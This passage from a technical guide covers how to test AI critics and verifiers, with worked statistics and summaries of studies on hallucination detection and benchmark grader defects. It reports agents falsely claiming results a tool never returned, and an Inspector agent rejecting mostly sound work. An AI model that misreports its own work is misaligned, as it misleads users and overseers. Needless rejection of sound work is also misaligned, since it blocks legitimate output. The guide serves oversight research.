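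The skill therefore carried over to some extent, but the two results cannot show how much harder the natural bugs were, because a preference for one critique over another is not a catch rate. Collections of natural bugs also tend to contain bugs that somebody has already noticed, which are probably easier to catch than average. A critic from 2024 is also a poor guide to the size of the gap for current models.

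Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that planting errors is somewhat artificial and that the mix of planted errors may differ from what models produce. They did not compare planted and natural errors on the same material, but one of their results suggests why planted errors might be easier to catch. They asked programmers to find the flaws in arguments about whether a program was correct. The programmers' explanations matched the reference explanation 60% of the time when the argument reached the wrong verdict, but only 26% of the time when it reached the right verdict for a bad reason. Some of that drop may reflect disagreement about what the flaw was, but models had the same difficulty.

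Most of the errors that Recchia and colleagues planted in mathematics and science solutions lead to a wrong final answer. A critic can detect such an error by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, without reading the reasoning closely. That doesn't work when a faulty argument reaches a true conclusion, as often happens in research reports. A test set should therefore include planted errors that leave the conclusion correct.

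Developers can measure how the critic's recall differs between planted and natural errors in their own system. They plant errors in one set of the generator's outputs, have experts check all of another set from the same tasks for natural errors, and calculate recall on each set. If the critic caught 85% of the planted errors and 60% of the natural ones, the planted set would still be useful for comparing versions of the critic, but 85% would be too high an estimate of the share of errors it catches in use.

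### How many planted errors people find

Medical journals were testing human reviewers with planted errors long before language models existed. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted for publication and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a review commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses.

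Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, ran a larger experiment with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. Each reviewer was due to receive three papers in succession, each with nine major and five minor errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third (29% to 33%). Training some reviewers between papers had only small effects.

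These figures probably understate what the reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw can recommend rejection without listing everything else. Reviewers found biased randomisation most often. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection identified it, compared with under 40% of the others. A critic told to list every fault has a different task, so its recall isn't directly comparable with the reviewers'.

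The journal experiments also had no clean controls. Every reviewer received a faulty paper, so the experiments didn't measure how often reviewers object to sound work. A critic that found six of the nine major errors would seem to outperform the reviewers, but it might have found them only by raising many more objections.

For a fair human baseline, people should review the same items as the critic, including some without errors. In Recchia and colleagues' study of GPT-4's medical answers, an individual clinician rejected 44% of 160 flawed answers and 8% of 62 sound ones. The questions were unusually hard, but a critic that misses half the errors in such material may still match a single expert.

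### When people check only some of the outputs

Once a critic is in use, people tend to check only the outputs it flags. This causes *verification bias*, the distortion that arises when the critic's verdict determines which outputs get checked. The term comes from medicine, where doctors often give the definitive test only to patients whose screening result was positive.

In the first batch of 1,000 claims, the example critic flagged 135, of which 40 were faulty. If people check only those 135 claims, they can calculate precision (30%) but not recall, because they don't know how many of the 865 claims the critic passed are faulty. If 10 are faulty, recall is 80%, and if 100 are faulty, it is 29%. If people check only the passed claims, they will find the 10 misses but not the 40 catches or the 95 false alarms, so they can't calculate recall or the false alarm rate.

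The developer can fix this by also checking a random sample of the accepted claims. Suppose the developer checks all 135 flagged claims and 173 of the accepted ones, or one in five, and finds 2 faulty claims among the accepted ones. Each represents five accepted claims, so the estimate is 10 misses and a recall of 80%. This estimate is very uncertain. Finding 2 errors in such a sample is consistent with anything from 2 to about 33 misses overall, so recall could be anywhere from 55% to 95%. Checking a larger sample of accepted claims narrows the range.

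In a study by Tacke and colleagues, one agent, the Creator, writes a model of how a material responds to stress, and another, the Inspector, reviews the code against nine physical constraints. The system normally exports approved models and sends rejected ones back for revision. For the study, it also exported a random subset of the rejected models, and the researchers tested both groups numerically.

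With Claude Opus 4.7 in both roles and no access to the numerical tests, 95% of the models the Inspector approved were sound, but so were 97% of those it rejected. Only one of the rejected models in the sample had a real violation. If the researchers had tested only the approved models, they would have had no sign that nearly all the rejections were mistaken. Tacke and colleagues describe the Inspector's behaviour as conservative and desirable, but a cautious critic should reject a larger share of the faulty models than of the sound ones.

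A rough calculation suggests that this Inspector was no more likely to reject a faulty model than a sound one. Across runs with and without the tests, it approved 85% of the first proposals. At that rate, it would approve 85 of every 100 models, about 4 of them faulty, and reject 15, fewer than 1 of them faulty. Its recall would then be about 10% and its false alarm rate about 15%, though the recall figure is only a rough guide because it rests on a single violation. The share of sound exported models rose from 90% to 95% when the Inspector was added, but that is a difference of about six models in 120, which could be due to chance.

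The Inspector role worked differently with Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. 63% of the rejected models had real violations, but so did 40% of the approved ones. When the Inspector could run the numerical tests, violations were present in 80% of the models it rejected and 17% of those it approved.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

Experts miss some errors even when they check everything. Having two reviewers work independently makes it possible to estimate how many they missed. Suppose reviewer A finds 30 errors in a set of reports, reviewer B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. Together they have found 36 different errors.

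B found 18 of A's 30 errors, or 60%. If B finds 60% of all errors, then B's 24 errors are 60% of the total, and the total is 40:

estimated total = (errors A found × errors B found) / errors both found = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

About 4 errors therefore remain unseen. This calculation is the *capture-recapture* method, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Because the numbers here are so small, sampling error alone would allow a total anywhere from the 36 errors already found to about 45.

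The method assumes that B is equally likely to find an error whether or not A found it. Shared blind spots break this assumption. Suppose the reports also contain 10 invalid correlations that neither reviewer has the statistical training to recognise. The two lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 40, but the true total would be 50. A critic that found 32 of the 40 would seem to have 80% recall, but its real recall could be as low as 64%. A milder version of this problem occurs whenever some errors are harder than others for both reviewers to find. Two language models of the same family are especially likely to share blind spots, so they make poor independent reviewers.

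Other failures push the estimate up. If A concentrates on citations and B on statistics, their lists will overlap less and the estimate will be too high. False alarms also raise it, because they usually appear on only one list. If 4 of the 6 errors that only B reported turn out not to be errors, the estimate falls from 40 to 33. Someone therefore needs to confirm every reported error before the calculation.

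### When the answer key is wrong

A few wrong labels can distort a critic's scores badly. Suppose the key for the first batch wrongly lists 10 of the 950 sound claims as faulty, which makes 1% of all the labels wrong. The example critic correctly passes 9 of these claims, but they are scored as misses. It wrongly flags the other one, which is scored as a catch. Its measured recall falls from 80% (40 of 50) to 68% (41 of 60).

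The opposite mistake mostly affects precision. If the key lists 10 of the 50 faulty claims as sound and the critic flags 8 of them, those 8 correct warnings count as false alarms. Measured recall stays at 80%, but precision falls from 30% to 24%.

Official answer keys contain such mistakes. Zhang and colleagues audited the programs and judges that decide whether an agent passed each task in six benchmarks. They had them grade attempts whose correctness had been established separately and looked for wrong verdicts.

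| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong attempt or reject a correct one |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 33 tasks accept an attempt with a small error; on 24 more, doing nothing passes the database comparison |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks to an incomplete solution |
| MCP-Atlas (tool use) | 500 | 72 tasks get a different verdict when the judge sees the same input again; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
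| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | 33 | 6 tasks accept a defective output |
| TB-Science 0.1 (scientific computing) | 39 | 3 tasks accept a defective output |

The last two rows count only the tasks whose reference solution worked in the researchers' own setup. Most of the defects made the official checks too lenient. In one Agents' Last Exam task that involves processing customer transactions, the official check gives full marks even if the agent assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". A critic that objected to that work would be right, but the benchmark would record a false alarm.

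These counts are probably too low, because they include only cases where an attempt that the researchers ran received a wrong verdict. On Agents' Last Exam, an LLM agent read the checking programs and reported 723 suspected defects. Another agent tried to refute each report, and 158 survived. The researchers then tried to confirm 70 of these by running an attempt. They confirmed 36 and refuted 2, and nearly all the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks. They also tested the auditing agent on one sound checking program and one with a planted defect. It judged both correctly, but two cases are too few to measure its recall or false alarm rate.

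Zhang and colleagues trust an official check's verdicts only if it accepts the reference solution, accepts some attempts and rejects others. On two of the benchmarks, the check must also give the same verdicts in three repeated runs, and deleting any one of its tests must change the verdict on at least one attempt. If deleting a test changes no verdicts, the attempts are too easy to show whether that test works. A person also examines every case where the verdict differs from what the researchers intended.

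Developers can use the last condition with any critic by reviewing each case where the critic and the key disagree. They also need to review a random sample of the agreements. Reviewing only the disagreements reintroduces verification bias, because it corrects wrong labels that count against the critic but misses cases where the critic and the key make the same mistake, so the critic's scores can only improve.

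### When experts disagree

Some labels are open to dispute. Two clinicians each answered the 319 medical questions in *FindTheFlaws*, spending a median of 29 minutes on each. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer. The official answer may be wrong, the question may be very hard, or British and American practice may differ. Recchia and colleagues marked these questions as unreliable and reported results only for the other 222.

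Selecting mainly questions on which GPT-4's answer differed from the official one probably raised the number of disputes, because a wrong official answer is one reason for such a difference. Any test set built from a strong model's apparent failures will accumulate faulty labels in the same way.

Two reviewers judged 2,383 sentences in the surgery arguments. Both found a problem in 598, and only one did in another 479. Recchia and colleagues excluded the 479 disputed sentences from scoring, which gives cleaner labels but removes borderline cases that a critic will meet in practice. A developer who excludes disputed items should state how many there were and ideally report how often the critic flags them.

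Disagreement among human annotators also limits what a test can show. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which judges whether an agent has completed a task on the web. At least two people labeled each of 106 runs. On whether the task succeeded, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57, and the verifier agreed with the human labels at 0.58. On how well the agent carried out the steps, kappa was 0.36 to 0.45 between annotators and 0.43 between the verifier and the human labels.

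Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. That is a reasonable reading, but it doesn't mean the verifier is as accurate as an expert. When the labels are this uncertain, the test cannot distinguish an excellent verifier from one that is as inconsistent as the annotators.

The annotators first judged each run without seeing the verifier's output. After seeing its verdict and reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their judgments on whether the task had succeeded, nearly all from success to failure. Kappa between the annotators and the verifier rose from 0.39 to 0.63. The verifier may have pointed out failures the annotators had missed, or the annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so experts should label the test items before seeing the critic's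 output. If the critic's reasons later suggest that a label is wrong, another expert should decide without knowing which judgment came from the critic.

### How many errors a test needs

For a recall of r, the number of errors needed to estimate it within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is approximately:

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / d²

If the expected recall is 80%, a margin of 5 percentage points requires 246 known errors. A margin of 10 points requires 62, and a margin of 3 points requires 683. The example critic's 80% recall in the first batch came from 50 errors, so that estimate has a margin of about 11 points.

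If 5% of claims are faulty, experts would have to label about 4,900 claims to find the 246 errors needed, which is a strong practical reason to plant errors rather than rely on naturally occurring ones. Measuring recall separately for hallucinations, invalid correlations and unjustified conclusions would require 246 errors of each type. The number of sound items has to be calculated separately. Estimating a false alarm rate of 10% to within 2 points requires 865 of them.

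A test set can look large but contain very few items of one class. The error rates reported for Rosset and colleagues' external test imply that only about 17 of the 106 runs were successful. The verifier rejected 31% of those, but the small sample gives that figure a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The verifier caught 92% of the failed runs, and this estimate is much more precise because it is based on about 89 runs.

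The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. Errors in the same report share a subject, a writing style and often a cause, so a critic that misses one is more likely to miss the others. The required number of errors is therefore multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of errors per report and ρ is the correlation between the critic's results on errors in the same report. With 12 errors per report and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 2.1, so the test needs about 517 errors instead of 246. Spreading the errors over more reports is usually better than adding more errors to each.

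A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence, because a critic that catches all 30 planted errors could still miss nearly 10% of such errors in general.

You need fewer known errors to compare two critics if both judge the same items, because only the errors that one catches and the other misses affect the comparison. Suppose both judge 246 errors, and critic B catches 21 that critic A misses, while A catches 9 that B misses. B's recall is only about 5 percentage points higher, and their margins of error overlap. But if the critics were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so the test gives fairly good evidence that B is better.

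## Testing whether a critic catches hallucinations

The purifier report cites a randomised trial that nobody ran. To test whether a critic catches errors like this, a developer needs a label for every claim in the report, and each label must be based on evidence that another person could check.

### From a report to labelled claims

1. *Split the text into single claims.* The sentence "A 2019 trial of 120 children found that purifiers halved asthma attacks, mostly in winter" contains at least four claims: the trial exists, it had 120 children, attacks halved, and most of the fall came in winter. One label for the whole sentence would hide which part is wrong. Each claim also has to keep the words that make it true. If the trial enrolled only children with a dust-mite allergy, dropping that phrase turns a sound claim into a faulty one, and the person who split the text has introduced the error.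 Every critic in a comparison should get the same list of claims.

2. *Fix the evidence.* Before anyone labels a claim, the developer saves copies of the documents, search results and tool outputs that count as evidence. Web pages change, so a claim that a page supported in March can look like an invention in June.

3. *Label each claim.* A claim is *supported* if the evidence contains or implies it, *contradicted* if the evidence conflicts with it, and *unsupported* if the evidence does neither. An unsupported claim may still be true.

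4. *Compare the critic's flags with the labels.* Contradicted and unsupported claims both count as faulty, but recall needs a separate figure for each, because a critic that only looks for conflicts will miss claims that the sources never mention.

Some graders don't distinguish contradicted claims from unsupported ones. The rubric in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) scores a fact zero if the cited page contradicts it, omits it or leaves it unverifiable. This is simple to apply, but the three cases need different responses. A contradicted claim needs correcting, while an unsupported one needs a source or should be removed. If a claim is unverifiable only because the page failed to load, the result is an abstention, and the claim may be correct.

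### Four kinds of hallucination

Different evidence settles different kinds of hallucination, so a test set should label the kind as well as the fault.

| Kind | Example from the purifier pipeline | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with a supplied source | The report gives a 40% fall in attacks, but the supplied paper gives 14% | The passage in the supplied paper |
| False statement about the world | The report claims that HEPA filters remove carbon monoxide | Reliable outside sources, whether or not the pipeline had them |
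| Invented citation | The report cites the trial that nobody ran | Trial registries, journal archives and library catalogues |
| False report of the agent's own work | The analysis agent claims to have adjusted for income, but never ran that analysis | The log of tool calls and their results |

Researchers call a claim's agreement with the supplied material *faithfulness* and its agreement with the world *factuality*. A claim can pass a check for one and fail a check for the other. For example, a writing agent that accurately copies an error from a supplied paper produces a claim that is faithful but false.

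Some benchmarks define hallucination more broadly. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) includes faulty reasoning, such as counting a carrot as a fruit. Its share of hallucinated outputs ranges from about 40% to about 95% depending on the type of task, so precision and F1 are not comparable across task types.

Citations need particular care because a real source can fail to support the claim attached to it. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) distinguishes whether a link opens from whether the page covers the right topic, and a citation can pass both checks and still not support the claim. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, one report claimed that the UK competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024 and cited the official case page. That page is about the investigation but gives the closing date as 3 November. Overall,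 10% to 20% of the claims in the test could not be verified from their citations.

A correct statement can also come with a false citation. Another report gave the correct price for Synopsys's purchase of Ansys, $35 billion, but cited a page that the benchmark's researchers could not find. They searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and concluded that the page had never existed. Its absence from the archive is good evidence but not proof, since the archive doesn't hold every page. The label for such a claim should record that the statement is true and the citation is false, because the right fix is a new citation.

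Readers can't tell from the finished text alone that an agent has falsely reported its own work. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which several agents had to look for anomalies in the water flow of an industrial chiller. The detection tool returned nothing, but the summarising agent told the user that it had found anomalies. The test set also needs runs in which a tool fails and the agent reports the failure honestly, because the LLM judge in this study sometimes flagged those as hallucinations.

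These checks are difficult even with a complete log. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) compares the numbers in papers written by AI research agents with the agents' own results. The logs contain thousands of entries, and many hold the same value for different quantities. In the purifier pipeline, 0.14 might be both an effect size and the share of missing data. A critic that searches the log for 0.14 will find a match even if the report uses the number for the wrong quantity.

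### What the critic can see

The same critic can score differently depending on the evidence it is given. For example, the Relevant Content check in *Cited but Not Verified* reads only the first 5,000 characters of each source. A critic given only that extract would flag a sound claim if the supporting evidence were in a table near the end of a long paper.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of multi-agent research systems, annotators compare each sentence of a report with the planning agent's plan, the research agents' notes and a list of the web addresses those agents verified. Under this rule, a writing agent that accurately repeats a mistake in a research note counts as faithful. This helps identify which agent introduced an error, but finding out whether the report is true also requires checking it against the original pages.

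The judge that Badave and colleagues tested received the question, the expected answer, the agent's thinking and its final response. Its prompt had no separate field for tool results, although an empty tool result exposed the chiller error. A critic in a working pipeline would not have the expected answer. The judge's score therefore measures performance on a different task from the one that most critics perform.

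Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured how much verdicts depend on the record shown. They took about 2,200 finished items from four agent benchmarks and prepared several versions of each record without running any agent again. One version was the full record. The others hid part of it in ways that resemble real systems:

- *Grouped actions.* Several tool calls and their results appear as one higher-level action.
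- *Delegation.* Part of the work appears as a task given to another agent, whose steps are hidden.
- *Compacted history.* A marker replaces an earlier stretch of the run, as when a system shortens its history to save space.

Each shortened record also had a restored version that included the hidden steps. Both versions had the same task, outcome, correct label and question for the verifier. Seven models judged the records, each using four procedures.

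Of the verdicts that were right on the full record, 31.0% failed when actions were grouped, 30.9% under delegation and 20.3% with compacted history. A failure is either a wrong verdict or no usable verdict, and the proportion of each depended heavily on the procedure. The next table gives the figures for delegation, the condition closest to a multi-agent pipeline.

| Procedure | Became wrong | Gave no verdict |
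|---|---|---|
| Judge the record directly | 16.5% | 0.8% |
| Decide first whether the visible evidence is sufficient | 10.4% | 23.6% |
| Ask for the hidden steps if they are needed | 16.5% | 7.0% |
| Audit the evidence-based verdict a second time | 9.2% | 41.0% |

Judging directly isn't clearly the best procedure, even though it has the lowest total. A verifier that gives no verdict when evidence is missing may be working well, provided that the system holds the work back. The direct verifiers usually guessed instead, and leaned towards approval. On the two benchmarks with accept-or-reject labels, hiding part of the record turned 41.3% of their correct rejections into acceptances, but only 6.6% of their correct acceptances into rejections. If a critic with 80% recall on full records lost 41.3% of its catches and gained no new ones, its recall would fall to 47%.

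Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the failed verdicts and spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived. This is good evidence that missing information caused most of the failures, but some were noise. In a smaller experiment with two models and two benchmarks, asking again with the same incomplete record recovered 22.5% to 33.1% of the failed verdicts. Some of the original correct verdicts were probably lucky too, since Gemini 3.7 Flash had a balanced accuracy of only 57% when it judged full records directly on ATBench, a set of agent safety cases.

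The benchmarks cover safety, quality of work and preferences between runs, so the percentages are not hallucination detection rates. The compacted records also contain only a marker where a real system might keep a summary. A good summary would preserve more evidence, though one written by a language model can contain hallucinations.

A developer can repeat the comparison by testing the critic twice, once with the full log and once with the record it normally receives. If recall is much higher with the full log, giving the critic more of the log will probably help more than changing its prompt.

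Access to web search also affects how well a critic catches hallucinations. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave search results to five Qwen3 models and found that they detected, located and corrected factual errors better. The stronger models gained little, and poor search results limited the gains. Reports of a critic's score should therefore state whether the critic could search and which documents and logs it received.

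### Noticing, locating and correcting an error

In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether models could notice, locate and correct scientific *confabulations*, which are fluent, plausible but false statements. They took highly rated answers from Reddit's AskScience forum and had a language model plant an error in each, either by reversing a statement or by swapping a term, such as RNA for DNA. Human annotators kept only the errors that were plausible, false and correctly marked, which left 1,001 examples.

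GPT-4o could tell whether an answer contained an error 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When an answer contained an error, it located swapped terms 47% of the time and reversed statements 66% of the time. When the wrong term was already marked, it supplied the original term only 28% of the time, though this figure is probably too low because the scoring required an exact match and would reject a correct synonym.

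Wang and colleagues examined 5,826 failed attempts by all their models to find a swapped term. In about 61% of them, the model pointed to something unrelated to the error, often another technical term. A correct yes-or-no verdict from such a model is weak evidence that it has found the error.

These models are now old, but Qiu and colleagues found a similar gap in newer ones. They planted errors in Wikipedia passages and in material from question-answering datasets, then tested 14 models. On the English text, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected errors with 85% accuracy, located the faulty passages with an F1 of 73%, and correctly replaced 86% of the passages it located. GPT-5.4 scored 71%, 43% and 64% on the same three measures.

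The models could also answer "uncertain" for half a point, so recall can overstate how many false descriptions a model flagged. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a published recall of 53.4% on English descriptions of things that don't exist, but 46.6 points of that came from answering "uncertain" 93.2% of the time. It flagged only 6.8% of the descriptions, so a pipeline that let uncertain claims through would publish nearly all of them. Gemini 3 Flash flagged about 88%, but this part of the test has no false alarm rate, so its higher score could be due to a readiness to flag anything unfamiliar.

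### Hallucinations in the record of an agent's work

Qiu and colleagues also planted errors in real agent runs. In some, the agent plans from a premise it made up. In others, it passes invented or unsuitable inputs to a tool, or misreads what the tool returned. Half of the test runs were sound. In English, GPT-5.4 had the highest accuracy, at 72.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly lower. In Chinese, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 64.6%, and no other model exceeded 55%.

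These scores are far below the 84% to 85% that Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved on factual text. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model can check a fact about the world against what it learned in training, but to check an agent's run it has to follow instructions, tool calls and results that are unique to that run. Newer models may do better, but given these scores, a critic shouldn't be the only safeguard against false reports of an agent's work.

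Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, used errors that agents had made on their own. They collected 693 runs from seven agent frameworks, 443 of them with hallucinations, and had people mark the step where each error began. GPT-5 was the best at judging whether a run contained a hallucination, with an F1 of 70.2% averaged over the two classes. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at finding the responsible step, but found it only 41.1% of the time. For tool-use errors, the five proprietary models found the step 11.6% of the time on average.

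Checking the run one step at a time raised GPT-5's success rate at finding the step responsible for a hallucination from 32.7% to 42.7%. But GPT-5 read more than three times as many tokens and got slightly worse at judging whether the run contained a hallucination.

The two benchmarks produce very different results for the same models. Llama 3.3 70B found the responsible step in 7.2% of Liu and colleagues' hallucinated runs but scored 70.4% on the same task with Qiu and colleagues' English runs. For Qwen3-32B, the figures are 21.2% and 68.8%. Planted errors may be easier to locate than natural ones, but selection also contributed. Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four LLM judges agreed completely, which left the difficult cases. Two of those judges were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so this may have lowered those two models' scores in particular. Neither benchmark provides a localisation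 rate that a developer could expect in ordinary use.

Liu and colleagues also count a run as hallucinated only if its final answer is wrong. If an agent invented a tool result but still reached the right answer, the run would count as sound, and a critic's objection would count as a false alarm. This definition suits work on the causes of wrong answers, but not a pipeline whose users rely on the reported method as well as the result.

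Badave and colleagues' results show how a high base rate of hallucinations can make a judge look more accurate than it is. Human reviewers found hallucinations in 153 of 224 runs. The judge caught 141 of them, a recall of 92%, and had an F1 of 0.855. But its precision of 79.7% implies that it also flagged 36 of the 71 runs without hallucinations, a false alarm rate of 51%. Because hallucinations were so common, a judge that flagged every run would still have an F1 of 0.812.

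The judge also caught some kinds of error much more often than others. Among the runs that both it and the reviewers flagged, it missed 10 of the 13 cases in which an agent referred to something that didn't exist in the record, and 15 of the 19 cases of faulty logic. It still got credit for these runs because it had flagged them for other reasons.

### A citation check with counts

Suppose the purifier pipeline writes 20 reports with 20 claims each, and experts find that the saved evidence supports 340 of the 400 claims. Some of the supported claims have no citation because they come from the pipeline's own calculations. The next table compares four critics by how many claims of each type they flag.

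| Type of claim | Number | Flags anything uncited | Checks that the source exists | Does both | Reads the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, with a citation | 270 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Supported, without a citation | 70 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 20 |
| Real source contradicts it | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Real source doesn't address it | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Cited source doesn't exist | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
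| No citation and no support | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 16 |
| **Recall** | | 33% | 17% | 50% | 80% |
| **False alarm rate** | | 21% | 0% | 21% | 10% |
| **Precision** | | 22% | 100% | 30% | 59% |

The critic that checks whether sources exist has perfect precision but misses 50 of the 60 faulty claims. It would have perfect recall on a test set where every faulty claim cited an invented source. The critic that flags anything uncited would have perfect precision and recall on a test set where every sound claim had a citation and every faulty claim lacked one. Even together, the two critics miss all 30 claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. A test set therefore needs faulty claims that cite real sources, and sound claims without citations as controls.

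The drop in hallucinations after flagged claims are deleted can also mislead. If the writing agent deletes every claim that the combined critic flags, the number of faulty claims falls from 60 to 30, or from 3 per report to 1.5, but the reports also lose 70 correct claims. A developer could accurately announce that hallucinations have halved, though deleting half of all the claims at random would have halved them too.

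The share of faulty claims is harder to improve by accident, because deleting claims at random leaves it at about 15%. It is still not enough to judge a critic without a count of what the reports lost.

| After deleting every flagged claim | Faulty claims left | Share of remaining claims that are faulty | Correct claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 60 | 15% | 0 |
| Flags anything uncited | 40 | 13% | 70 |
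| Checks that the source exists | 50 | 13% | 0 |
| Does both | 30 | 10% | 70 |
| Reads the evidence | 12 | 4% | 34 |

The first two critics leave almost the same share of faulty claims, but one removes 70 correct claims and the other removes none. The critic that reads the evidence removes 48 faulty claims but also 34 correct ones, or 10% of the correct claims. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which correct claims it removes, since losing a report's main finding does more damage than losing a background detail.

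Deletion can also remove true statements that were counted as faulty. If 4 of the 10 claims with non-existent sources are true, as the claim about the price of Ansys was, deleting them loses correct information that a new citation would have kept. These 4 belong in a separate count, because the critic was right to flag them and the repair caused the loss.

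## Testing whether a critic catches invalid correlations and unjustified conclusions

The purifier report contains a correctly calculated correlation of −0.95 and an accurate description of its survey of purifier owners. Both would pass a check of every number and citation, but the report's inferences from them are invalid, so an expert has to judge what the evidence supports.

The label also depends on how the report words the claim. The same survey supports "owners had fewer attacks" but not "purifiers prevent attacks". A developer can avoid some disputes over labels by simulating the data, because whoever writes the simulation knows whether the purifiers in it prevent attacks.

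### Invalid correlations to plant

The method for planting errors described earlier also works here, but the fault usually goes into the data or the analysis instead of the text. Each matched clean version below has a headline result that looks much the same but passes the check.

| Fault | Example | Check that exposes it | Matched clean version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Richer households buy more purifiers and also have fewer attacks | Compare owners and non-owners with similar incomes | Owners have fewer attacks at every income level |
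| Shared time trend | Sales rise and admissions fall for unrelated reasons | Correlate the year-to-year changes | The changes move together too |
| Selection | A clinic enrols only people who own a purifier or have frequent attacks | Find out who could enter the sample | The clinic enrols people regardless of either |
| Leakage (the inputs contain information from after the outcome) | A model "predicts" attacks from prescriptions written after them | Compare the dates of the inputs and the outcome | The model uses only earlier prescriptions |
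| Many comparisons | The agent tests 100 symptoms and reports the one with p = 0.03 | Count the tests in the log | The agent planned and ran a single test, with p = 0.03 |
| Wrong tool setting | The software counts unanswered questions as "no attacks", and owners skip more questions | Rerun the analysis without the unanswered questions | The setting is right and the result is similar |

In the selection example, the clinic enrolled non-owners only if they had frequent attacks, so owners in the sample look healthier even if purifiers do nothing.

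Confounding can produce an equally convincing correlation. Suppose a survey covers 500 richer households, 400 of which own a purifier, and 500 poorer households, 100 of which own one. Attacks occur in 10% of the richer households and 30% of the poorer ones, whether or not they own a purifier. Overall, 70 of the 500 owners have attacks (14%), compared with 130 of the 500 non-owners (26%). Owners are about half as likely to have attacks, even though the purifiers do nothing. In the clean version, the rates are 14% for owners and 26% for non-owners at both income levels, so the overall figures are the same.

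A critic that sees only the headline figures can't tell these two versions apart, nor can it distinguish the two reports with p = 0.03, which differ only in the log. Evaluators should therefore state whether the critic had the data and the log. If the survey didn't collect income data, the critic can't run the check and should say that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of purifiers from the effect of wealth.

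### Two trends that have nothing to do with each other

Nine years of invented figures show how a strong correlation can disappear when the trends are removed.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purifier sales (thousands) | 40 | 49 | 52 | 64 | 70 | 80 | 82 | 93 | 100 |
| Change in sales | | +9 | +3 | +12 | +6 | +10 | +2 | +11 | +7 |
| Asthma admissions (hundreds) | 100 | 93 | 89 | 84 | 82 | 76 | 69 | 66 | 60 |
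| Change in admissions | | −7 | −4 | −5 | −2 | −6 | −7 | −3 | −6 |

The correlation between two series x and y, with means x̄ and ȳ, is:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The correlation between the yearly totals is −2,153 / √(3,374 × 1,403), or −0.99. For the eight yearly changes, it is 4 / √(94 × 24), or 0.08. Admissions fell by 7 in the year when sales grew least and by only 5 in the year when sales grew most. Apart from the two trends, the figures show no connection between sales and admissions.

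The second result doesn't prove that sales and admissions are unrelated. With only eight changes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.66 to 0.74. If purifiers took several years to improve people's health, the effect might also not show up in year-to-year changes. A critic that concludes there is no connection is therefore making an unjustified claim too. The correct objection is that the correlation of −0.99 is no evidence of a link beyond the shared trends.

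For the clean version, the developer can reorder the same eight changes in admissions so that the larger falls mostly come in years of larger sales growth. The series becomes 100, 95, 91, 84, 81, 74, 72, 66, 60. It starts and ends at the same values as before, and its yearly totals correlate with sales at −1.00 after rounding, but now the changes correlate at −0.86. A critic should accept the claim that sales and admissions moved together from year to year. It should still object if the report says that purifiers caused the fall.

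### Testing whether the evidence supports the conclusion

Before seeing any critic's output, an expert takes each conclusion in the test set and writes down the claim, the evidence offered for it, the missing premise (what else would have to be true for the claim to follow), and the strongest claim the evidence supports without that premise.

| Fault | Claim | Evidence | Missing premise | Strongest supported claim |
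|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal overclaiming | Purifiers prevent attacks | Owners in a survey had fewer attacks | Owners would have had as many attacks as non-owners if they had no purifier | Owners in the survey had fewer attacks |
| Overgeneralisation | Purifiers help people with asthma | A sound trial in children with a dust-mite allergy | Other people with asthma respond in the same way | Purifiers helped the children in the trial |
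| Invalid proof step | a = b | a² = b² | a and b do not have opposite signs | a = b or a = −b |

The proof step is the easiest to label because one counterexample disproves it (2 and −2 have the same square). Labelling the overgeneralisation takes medical judgment about how similar the other patients are, and experts may disagree.

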